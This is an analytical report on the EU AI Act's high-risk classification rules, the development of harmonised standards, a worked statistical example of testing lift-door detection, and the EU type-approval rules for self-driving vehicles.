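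The Commission's reason for leaving the patrol robot out of the high-risk tier is not very convincing. It says the robot has no safety function because it can only detect problems, not prevent or correct them. Yet the Commission's own list of safety functions begins with monitoring and detecting dangerous situations, and the Commission classes as high-risk a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, which seems only to detect them. A better reason might be that the plant has other alarms. The Commission argues similarly about a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, where the existing safety systems keep working independently. A maker of inspection robots would be unwise to rely on the patrol robot example. The robot may also enter the high-risk tier by the product route, because software that keeps it from running into workers plainly has a safety function.

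Under the Commission's interpretation, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if a member state has formally identified its operator as critical under a 2022 directive. The same traffic-light software can therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another. The provider may not know where it is high-risk, because operators do not have to disclose their status. The Commission replies that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that operators can require compliance in their purchasing contracts without giving the reason. This may work in practice, but the classification then depends on the buyer, even though the provider is supposed to settle it before sale.

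### Exceptions that providers grant themselves

A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk tier if its provider intends it for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for;
- improving finished human work, such as flagging contradictions in a decision that an official has already written;
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, as long as a person properly reviews the findings before anyone changes a decision;
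- preparing for an assessment, such as showing an official the relevant legal provisions.

The conditions for exemption all describe systems that do not materially influence the decision. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful", because the labels steer the official who reads them. A tool that recommends a result in a particular case does not count as preparatory either. A system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even though some risk may remain, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is harmless. The Commission therefore wants the conditions interpreted narrowly.

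A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any exception. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like people's performance at work, reliability or behaviour, so most tools that score job applicants or borrowers don't qualify. The Commission also gives the example of software that checks whether a company's recruiters are departing from earlier hiring patterns. This software would otherwise fit an exception, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

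The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must write down its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, but it does not need anyone's approval. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exceptions. Civil-society organisations objected to them during the negotiations because a provider would have a financial interest in deciding that the rules did not apply to it.

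The safeguards mostly work after the system is on sale. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Parliament and Council call registration crucial for public accountability, but in July 2026 they shortened the database entry, and providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt. A patients' group, for example, can still find out that a hospital's software is exempt, but not its maker's reasons.

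The complaint is weakest for scoring tools, because the rule on profiling already keeps most of them in the high-risk tier. It is stronger for software that sorts and filters files, where a small feature can change the classification and an outsider would struggle to notice. A wrong assessment also affects deployers, because their duties depend on the same classification. An employer that trusts the assessment will not assign anyone to oversee the system.

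### Two tests for a safety component

The product route applies to products that the laws in Annex I already regulate, such as lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices. The AI system is sometimes the product itself but more often part of one, in which case the route applies only if the system is a safety component. The Act has two tests for a safety component, and a system needs to meet only one of them.

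One test is whether the system has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone enters the robot's work area clearly meets this test. The evidence of intent is in the provider's own instructions, technical documentation and advertising.

Under the other test, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the system is for. The European Commission counts wrong outputs, late outputs and gradual loss of performance as failures, and requires the danger to be more than theoretical. Financial loss and inconvenience do not count as danger, but serious psychological trauma can. Applying this test requires an engineer to study the system's architecture and the ways it can fail, so a provider cannot change the result by describing the product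 differently.

The Commission illustrates the failure test with an AI system that saves energy by adjusting how a household gas boiler burns its fuel. Saving energy is not a safety function, but a flame with too little air produces carbon monoxide, which can kill the people in the house. The AI system is a safety component if the boiler's design allows an error by the system to cause a carbon monoxide hazard, a fire or an explosion.

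The condition about the boiler's design matters because a manufacturer might add a conventional controller that keeps the mixture of gas and air within safe limits, whatever the AI system's output. An error by the AI system would then only waste gas, so the system would probably not be a safety component. The manufacturer would have good reason to build the boiler this way even without the AI Act.

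A second AI system in the same house learns when the family is at home and schedules the heating to match. If it fails, the rooms are cold or the bill is higher, so it meets neither test. However, the Commission does not exempt every smart thermostat, because it accepts that some could endanger health, depending on their design and likely users. A thermostat sold for the homes of frail older people might be one, because a night without heating in January could harm them.

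Lane assistance in a car is similar to the boiler example. Its maker may intend it only to make driving more pleasant, but it can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly.

A single farm drone could carry one AI system that is a safety component and another that is not. The system that chooses where to spray chemicals is a safety component because it could spray someone nearby, even though its purpose is to use less of them. The system that forecasts the harvest is not, because a bad forecast costs the farmer money but normally injures nobody. The Commission adds in a footnote that the forecasting system would be a safety component in a particular product if its failure there could endanger someone. This might happen if the drone used the system's map of the field to decide where it was safe to land.

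A safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires a third party to assess the product. Gas appliances meet this condition because a notified body must examine them. Some laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside check by following harmonised standards, but the Commission treats those products as meeting the condition too. Otherwise, a toy maker could take its product out of the high-risk tier by choosing a different assessment procedure.

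### What the July amendment changed

The Commission published its draft twelve days after negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus and seven weeks before the date of the final text. The draft quotes the 2024 definition of a safety component, but the Commission evidently knew that the definition would change, because the draft explains "safety function" in almost the same words that the legislators then added to the Act.

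The European Parliament and Council changed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked making more systems high-risk than the Act's approach justified, which was also industry's complaint. The new text limits safety functions to those whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. It also excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Automating a machine is therefore not in itself a safety function in law. But whatever a system is used for, it is still a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety".

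Because of the override, the draft's main examples still hold:

| Example in the draft | Safety component? | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler optimiser that could cause carbon monoxide | Yes | Same answer. Optimisation alone no longer counts, but the dangerous failure does. |
| Heating scheduler | No | Same answer, and the new exclusion makes it clearer. |
| Lane assistance | Yes | Same answer, even if the maker calls it user assistance. Vehicle law sets the detailed requirements. |
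| Crop-spraying system | Yes | Same answer. If the sprayer is machinery, the requirements now come through machinery law. |
| Yield forecasting | No | Same answer, unless its failure could endanger someone. |
| Camera that stops an industrial robot | Yes | Same answer, but the requirements now come through machinery law. |

The amendment may have narrowed the failure test where only property is at risk. Suppose an AI system saves fuel in the gas heater of an unstaffed greenhouse, and its failure could ruin the crop but not hurt anyone. The general definition still covers failures that endanger property, and the Commission's draft counts this kind of damage. But the new exclusion covers optimisation, and the override mentions only "health and safety", so the system would seem to fall outside the high-risk tier. A lawyer could reply that the override also includes property, because the definition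 itself uses the phrase "health and safety of persons or property". The final guidelines should settle this question. The draft's main product examples don't, because a person could also get hurt in each of them.

In another change, the legislators have made clear that a connected product does not meet the condition in step 4 if it needs an outside assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals. For example, a smart speaker does not become high-risk just because a notified body has to check its antenna.

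The amendment partly addresses the complaint that the high-risk category is too broad, but less than the legislators' language suggests. Manufacturers of comfort and efficiency features can now rely on a clear text, but they still have to analyse how each feature could fail, which was probably the more expensive part of the work.

### Tools for every purpose

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This purpose is easy to establish for a product with one function, such as a boiler, but harder for a general assistant or software agent, which might both write poems and rank job applicants.

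The European Commission treats an autonomous system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies above all where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the provider's presentation promotes the excluded uses.

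If a company sells an office agent "for every task" and its promotional video shows the agent shortlisting job applicants, the agent is high-risk even if the terms of service prohibit using it for recruitment. To avoid this classification, the company would have to drop the video and clearly exclude recruitment in its instructions, contracts and advertising. The Commission does not ask the company to block the function technically, so two agents with identical abilities can fall into different risk tiers because their providers describe them differently.

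The law firm DLA Piper (2026), whose clients regularly ask about tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, reads this passage as effectively presuming that broadly marketed tools are high-risk, and warns that providers may find the presumption hard to rebut. The text of the Act also gives the objection some support, because it treats foreseeable misuse as outside a system's intended purpose. The Commission acknowledges this but then cites foreseeability as a reason to include uses in the intended purpose.

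The Commission's position is strong when a company advertises its agent for every task, because that in effect includes hiring. Its position is weaker if the provider has excluded hiring in good faith, customers ignore the exclusion, and an authority finds one careless sentence in a brochure, because a court might well call the customers' use misuse.

Customers can also become providers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that builds an agent to sift CVs. If it builds the agent from a general tool that was not high-risk, it changes the tool's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. From December 2027, when the rules for listed uses start to apply, the original company will have to help such a customer comply, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion therefore protects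 the original company from both the provider's duties and the duty to help, and the customer may have to meet the requirements for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

### Agents and linked actions

An agent usually works through a series of steps, often with the help of other programs, so a provider could try to split a hiring system into parts that look harmless. One program copies qualifications from CVs into a table, another checks for missing documents, and a third compares the table with the job description and proposes a shortlist. On their own, the first two might qualify as performing narrow procedural tasks.

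The Commission's draft closes this loophole. When several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, they count as one system, and the exceptions do not apply to its parts. The draft explicitly extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls the clarification "particularly helpful" now that agentic systems are spreading. It is hard to see how the rules could work otherwise, because an agent often influences a decision through a combination of steps that are trivial by themselves.

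The draft is less clear about how far this goes. One paragraph keeps the exceptions available for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision. Another denies them to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. Read literally, the second paragraph would make a program that removes duplicate CVs high-risk merely because an agent runs it. The Commission probably did not mean this and could fix it by adding one clause to the final version.

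Adding a person to the process does not change a system's classification. The Commission reasons that a human reviewer cannot change what the system is for. Human oversight is also one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid those requirements by promising oversight. The human role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. If the hiring agent ranks the applicants and a recruiter approves each ranking, the agent is high-risk. If the recruiter reads the applications and chooses without the agent, which then only corrects the wording of the recruiter's written reasons, the agent may be exempt.

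## How does a legal duty become a test that an engineer can run?

The provider of a high-risk system has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, most of which are too general to test directly. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Before an engineer can test for that, someone has to decide what counts as an error, how many errors are too many and how much evidence is enough.

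As with other products, the law states the duty, and experts at the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC break it down into clauses that a company can follow. The company then designs tests for its own product and records the results in its technical documentation. Either the company or a notified body checks that documentation before the product is sold.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after release. The drafters of the logging standard changed this to "can", because "may" would have given the system permission to adapt.

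The draft standard *prEN 18229-1*, excerpted on iTeh Standards' page, shows how much a standard can add to the law. It first requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, which barely goes beyond Article 12. But the provider must then examine each hazardous situation it has identified and, if the harm would be irreversible, keep the logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute the harm. An auditor can check this by comparing the storage period with the time such harm takes to appear. The draft also counts as an event an expected change that does not happen, such as lift doors failing to reopen.

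### What the Commission asked for

In 2025 the Commission replaced its original request for standards with one that matched the final text of the Act. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation has no standard of its own, so the standards for these areas must cover it between them.

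Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each standard needs an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the Act and lists any relevant requirements it does not cover. The standards must reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. Accuracy means the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. The percentage of correct outputs is only one way to measure this.

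Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, without drafting or voting.

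JTC 21 had to write a new standard for the quality management system the Act requires, rather than adopt an international one. Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system for AI, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its goals and definitions do not match those of the system in the Act.

### One finished standard

That standard, EN 18286, is the first for the AI Act. It covers how a provider organises its work, from development and documentation to maintenance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it.

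The table shows the main standards and their latest known status. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and during an enquiry, national bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft. Most of the numbers come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

| Subject | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
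| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Evaluation of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
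| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

A provider will have trouble finding the standard on accuracy. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives prEN 18229-2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary under that title describes a standard on transparency. The Luxembourg list also describes it as a standard on transparency, and includes a draft on evaluating computer vision but none on accuracy in general.

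### Why the standards are late

The 2025 request set an unrealistic deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" the previous September and told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would extend into 2026.

Part of the delay came from how the committee worked. The Joint Research Centre reported in a brief shortly after the Act's adoption that members had often struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. Adam Leon Smith writes on Substack that few European standards committees in recent times have been as big or as varied as JTC 21, and that for some of the Act's requirements there was no state of the art to write down.

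The second reason is harder to fix with more meetings or staff. A standard needs a method that gives consistent results when two laboratories apply it to the same product. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an AI model may give different outputs to the same input, that its performance can fall sharply when the data change slightly, and that its provider may update it often. They suggest counting a test as reproducible if the measured properties, such as the error rate, stay stable under controlled changes in conditions, even if the outputs differ.

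In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies could also skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is reasonable, because a first edition could be published with faults that reviewers had already found.

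The measures did not bring all the standards in on time. The logging draft is due to be published on 30 May 2027, three months after the Commission's request expires, so the Commission may have to extend the request again. EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the other standards may take. It was about to enter its enquiry in late October 2025 and was cited almost a year later. At that pace, the drafts sent out in May 2026 would be citable around the spring of 2027, some months before the first high-risk rules apply in December. Drafts that had not reached their enquiry by the end of 2026 may not be citable by the time those rules apply.

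### What a cited standard is worth

A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the product has to show that it breaks the law. A provider that uses its own method has to justify it without that presumption.

If the standards bodies reject the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, including on fundamental rights, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These also give a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least as good. However, the Commission would face many of the same difficulties as JTC 21, since it too would lack established methods to cite.

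### Who checks the evidence

In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including employment and education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and needs no outside approval before sale. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented.

For the eighth area, biometrics, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied cited standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If standards are missing, a maker of face-recognition software may therefore need an outside audit, while a maker of hiring software follows the same procedure either way. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

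AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside check by following harmonised standards. The maker of a high-risk AI product can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. A notified body must assess every new lift, whichever standards the manufacturer follows. The notified body can ask for more evidence and run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough.

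### An illustrative example: lift doors

Suppose a company makes an AI camera system that monitors a lift's doorway and reopens the doors if anything is in the way. The system is high-risk because its failure could injure someone and because a notified body has to assess the lift. The figures in this example are invented.

The engineers first define a miss as a case where an object at least as thick as a child's finger is between the closing doors and the system does not signal them to reopen within 0.2 seconds. The company can then express "appropriate accuracy" as a maximum miss rate, which it derives from the harm it is prepared to accept.

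One lift closes its doors 400 times a day, and something is in the way 2% of the time. That makes 8 obstacles a day and 2,920 a year, or 2.92 million a year for 1,000 lifts. The doors also have a conventional force limiter, so only one miss in 100 injures anyone. The company decides to accept no more than three injuries a year across its 1,000 lifts. With p for the miss rate,

2,920,000 × p × 0.01 ≤ 3

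so p can be at most about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Next, the engineers need to know how many trials would demonstrate that rate. In each trial they place an obstacle between the closing doors and record whether the system reacts. If the trials are independent and the system misses with probability p, the chance of no misses in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

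n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the company needs about 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 trials without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At one trial every 20 seconds, that takes about a week of continuous testing.

A plan that tolerates one miss needs about 47,400 trials, and a plan that tolerates two needs about 63,000. The company has to choose its plan before it starts, because an engineer who adds trials after each miss until the figures look good no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

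A system that only just meets the limit, with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, has about a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires 30,000 trials without a miss. A system ten times better, with a rate of 1 in 100,000, passes 74% of the time. The company therefore has to build a much safer detector than its limit requires, or run a longer test.

Engineers can easily overestimate how independent their trials are. If they film 300 different arrangements of obstacle and lighting and repeat each one 100 times, they have 30,000 recordings but perhaps little more evidence than 300 trials would give. Having no failures in 300 trials supports an upper bound of only 1 in 100 on the failure rate.

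The company needs to limit false alarms as well as misses, because a system that always reported an obstacle would never miss one, but the lift would never leave. At one false alarm per 1,000 clear closings, each lift would reopen its doors unnecessarily about once every two and a half days.

### When the lift leaves the laboratory

At the maximum miss rate, the company should expect 292 misses a year across 1,000 lifts, or one per lift every three to four years. This forecast holds only if the obstacles and lighting in the tests match those in real buildings.

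Suppose the laboratory was well lit, but 5% of real obstacles are thin, dark objects in dim lobbies, such as dog leads. The system misses one in 100 of these and one in 10,000 of everything else. Its overall miss rate is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about 6 in 10,000. The expected number of misses rises from 292 to about 1,740 a year, and injuries rise from about 3 to 17. The test report would still be correct about the laboratory, and a larger test in the same room would not have found the problem.

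The company could install a light in the doorway, or add a curtain of infrared beams that works in the dark. It could also test separately in dim light, but would need another 30,000 trials without a failure to show the same rate. Instructions that rule out poorly lit lobbies would be cheaper, though building owners might not follow them.

Monitoring after sale may reveal problems that laboratory tests missed. If the force limiter records each time the doors touch something the camera did not report, the company should see about 24 such records a month. In dim lobbies like these, it would see about 145, enough to notice within weeks. The company would then have to correct the system and update its risk assessment.

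### Research on writing the requirements

In the lift example, the engineers could count misses. It is harder to specify fairness or transparency, and two groups of researchers have proposed ways to do it.

Di Scala and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO describe a gap between research on building trustworthy systems and research on the norms those systems should meet. They propose a common language to connect the two. A developer would describe what each component does, for example "detect object" or "rank items", and the language would link that function to the principles it supports or harms. In their example, a component that recommends items may support robustness by behaving consistently, but increase bias by favouring items that are already popular. Their position paper offers an initial design but no trial on a real system, and they warn that the language should not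 serve as a stamp of approval.

*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) starts from the documents that software teams already write and proposes combining two existing methods. PerSpecML guides a team through 60 concerns connected with 28 machine-learning tasks, from the user's experience to the data. AMDiRE places each resulting requirement in a structured set of documents covering why the system exists, what it should do and how it works. The combined approach would treat regulators as stakeholders, alongside users and engineers.

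They illustrate the idea with software that screens job applications, but have not yet tested it with a development team. Some of their sample entries show how difficult the last step is. One is that the system "must comply with EU AI Act requirements", which only repeats the duty. Another requires a plain-language explanation for every decision. A tester can check whether an explanation appears, but not whether it is correct or whether an applicant would understand it. For that, the team would need a further requirement, such as that nine out of ten applicants can identify the main reason for their rejection after reading it.

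Both proposals could help a team notice a missing requirement and trace each test back to a legal duty, but they don't give the team a way to choose the threshold a system must meet.

### Should private bodies settle public questions?

In the lift example, the company chose three injuries a year. If a harmonised standard set that figure, the unelected members of JTC 21 would make the choice instead. Critics object more strongly where rights are at stake. For example, a standard on bias might require hiring software either to select men and women at equal rates or to make mistakes about them equally often. If the share of qualified applicants differs between the two groups, useful software generally cannot do both, and this seemingly technical choice affects who gets a job.

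Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this objection to the European Ombudsman in 2025, arguing that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. Because the Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, the group wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and balance interests better.

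The European Commission replied in February 2026 that standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity". The Commission monitors the work and decides whether to cite the result, and Parliament or a member state can object after citation. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the required procedure and meets the legal requirements.

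This reply did not satisfy the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In a letter of 30 April, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she praised the Commission's cooperation but wrote that important issues remained, especially the lack of public access to agendas and minutes. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission had earlier said the minutes could not be widely shared "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons". Copyright is a weak reason to withhold the discussions behind a document with legal effect, and the committee could remove personal details.

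The claim that corporations dominate is harder to assess while the affiliations stay private. Civil society does take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But taking part does not guarantee influence, and large companies can afford to send experts to more meetings.

A better defence of the system is that standards can specify the process and the evidence while leaving the value judgement to the law. For example, CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Bisconti and Galisai add a practical reason for leaving these levels out. No single threshold would suit every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.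 They want general standards to define the methods and separate standards for each sector to set the limits.

On this argument, JTC 21 will not decide how much risk Europeans must accept, as critics charge, at least not through the general standards. But Article 9 does not define "acceptable" either, and when neither the law nor the standard sets a limit, the provider decides. Sector standards would give that decision to a committee instead.

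A standards committee may be the better choice for lifts, because engineers have long experience of what makes a door safe and people broadly agree that it should not injure passengers. There is no comparable agreement on how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable in hiring. The Commission could set such limits itself through common specifications, which the Act allows when standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. It would still need outside experts, but Parliament could question the responsible Commissioner about the limits.

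## What do the requirements ask of a self-driving vehicle?

Unlike Article 9 of the AI Act, vehicle law includes a numerical safety target. In 2022 the Commission suggested that a new self-driving system should aim for no more than one death in ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use a different measure, but they must show an approval authority that their vehicle adds no risk compared with a human driver. By then the Commission had two studies of trustworthy AI in self-driving vehicles, one by its own scientists and one by outside experts. The binding rules include counterparts to most of the studies' safety ideas, but not to several of their ideas on fairness and explanation.

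### The seven requirements in traffic

In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Joint Research Centre scientists Fernández Llorca and Gómez applied the 2020 assessment list to self-driving vehicles, which nobody had tried before as far as they knew. Their study is scientific advice and does not represent Commission policy.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe a self-driving vehicle as a set of AI systems in five layers. Localisation works out where the vehicle is, and scene understanding detects and interprets what is around it. Path planning chooses the next manoeuvre, control steers and brakes, and user interaction handles communication with people. The two researchers assessed the vehicle as a whole rather than layer by layer so that they could cover every criterion on the list. Using expert judgement rather than measurement, they rated how relevant and how mature each criterion was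 and how soon developers might meet it, then reviewed the research on each requirement.

| Requirement | Perception | Planning and control | Main gap in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Notice people who are trying to interact with the vehicle | Obey a request to stop | Showing people what the vehicle is doing |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resist attacks, such as altered road signs | Reach a safe stop after a fault | A measure of accuracy for the whole vehicle |
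| Privacy and data governance | Remove identities from images of passers-by | Keep the details that help predict their movements | Protecting data without making the vehicle less safe |
| Transparency | Log what the sensors detected | Explain manoeuvres to passengers and people outside | Tracing a decision to a component that learned from data |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Detect people equally well whatever their age, sex or skin tone | Keep all road users equally safe | Finding bias in existing detection systems |
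| Accountability | Give independent auditors access to recorded data | Let them examine how the system decides | Auditing without exposing trade secrets |

The remaining requirement, societal and environmental well-being, concerns transport as a whole more than any component of the vehicle. Fernández Llorca and Gómez expected driverless vehicles to eliminate jobs and thought new jobs would replace only some of them. They considered estimates of the wider effects very uncertain.

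Safety testing seems to have been the most advanced area. Developers could already combine simulation, closed tracks and real roads, although the tests lacked realistic human behaviour and had no scenarios for checking oversight, transparency or fairness. Traceability was much less mature. It was already difficult in conventional cars, and tracing components that learn from data was still an open research problem.

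Privacy can conflict with safety. A car cannot get every pedestrian's consent before filming them, so the study suggests processing the images in real time or removing identifying details. But blurring a face may prevent the planner from detecting whether that pedestrian has seen the car.

Oversight also works differently on a street than in an office, because people outside the vehicle have some control over it. The study warns that people who know a driverless car will always stop can abuse this by stepping into the road to block it.

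### Who should bear the risk?

In September 2020, a group of 14 experts appointed by the Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Of its 20 non-binding recommendations, six are about road safety, nine about data and algorithms, and five about responsibility.

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has often centred on a car that must choose whom to hit. The experts thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in such a crash, and looked instead at how it distributes risk during normal driving. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room when overtaking brings its own passengers closer to oncoming traffic. The experts would accept the outcome of an unavoidable crash as ethical if it resulted from a way of driving that aimed to make roads safer and to treat categories of road users more equally.

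The group also argued that no category of road user should be worse off than with conventional vehicles. Suppose self-driving cars reduced deaths among car passengers in a region from 60 a year to 20 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15. The cars would fail this test even though total deaths would fall by half. The group suggested that vehicles might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other people.

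The experts wanted manufacturers, operators and users to know their responsibilities before anything goes wrong. After a crash, someone must be able to explain what the vehicle did, and victims need an effective way to get compensation. The experts also called for a fair way of assigning blame, so that users are not held responsible for failures they could not have prevented.

The remaining recommendations include clear standards for tests on public roads, audits of algorithms, protection against discriminatory services, and informed consent to data collection. Another is that governments consider when a vehicle may break a traffic rule for safety, such as by crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room.

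### What an authority must approve

Before manufacturers can sell a new model of car in the EU, a national authority must approve it through a procedure called type-approval. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets the general safety requirements and defines a fully automated vehicle as one built to move "without any driver supervision". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the detailed rules for the driving systems of such vehicles. These rules originally covered three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a car park.

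Each driving system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to work. These include the area, type of road, time of day, rain, fog and light. The vehicle must recognise the limits of its domain and anticipate when it is about to exceed them. If a shuttle's domain excludes snow and it starts to snow, the shuttle must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre". It slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the safest place it can reach. It must do the same after a fault that prevents it from driving.

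The manufacturer may include a human operator in its safety concept, either inside the vehicle or at a control centre. The operator can ask the vehicle to stop or, when it is stationary, confirm a manoeuvre proposed by the system, but must not drive it. Passengers must also be able to request a stop. This allows for the limits of human reaction time, because no one has to take over the steering at the last moment.

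Under the regulation, when an accident is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics or put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. With these rules, the European Commission turned part of the ethics debate into law. It also requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, and did not take up the idea of exceptions to them.

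Approval does not entitle a vehicle to drive everywhere in the EU, because member states still regulate traffic and local transport services and do not have to designate areas or routes for driverless vehicles. *Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a report for national regulators, therefore advises them to adapt their own laws. Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026) reports that France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration in June to coordinate tests across borders.

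### From a principle to a braking distance

The regulation divides traffic scenarios into normal situations, critical ones such as a sudden obstacle, and failures of the vehicle itself. For some of the critical ones it sets exact limits. If another road user moves into the vehicle's lane, the vehicle must avoid a collision as long as the time left before impact is more than

t = v/(2b) + d + r/2

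Here v is the closing speed, b the maximum braking, d the delay before the brakes start to act and r the time they take to reach full force. For an ordinary car closing at 60 kilometres an hour (16.7 metres per second), the regulation assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds:

t = 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds

That is a gap of about 27 metres. If the other road user moves in closer than that, a collision may be unavoidable, and the vehicle has to reduce the harm.

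For a bus with standing passengers, the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared when a vehicle cuts in, presumably because harder braking could throw people to the floor. The limit then rises to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. When a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the assumption for the same bus returns to 6 metres per second squared. These technical values therefore reflect a decision about who bears the risk. The Commission accepted a higher risk of collision with other vehicles to protect standing passengers, but not a higher risk to pedestrians or cyclists.

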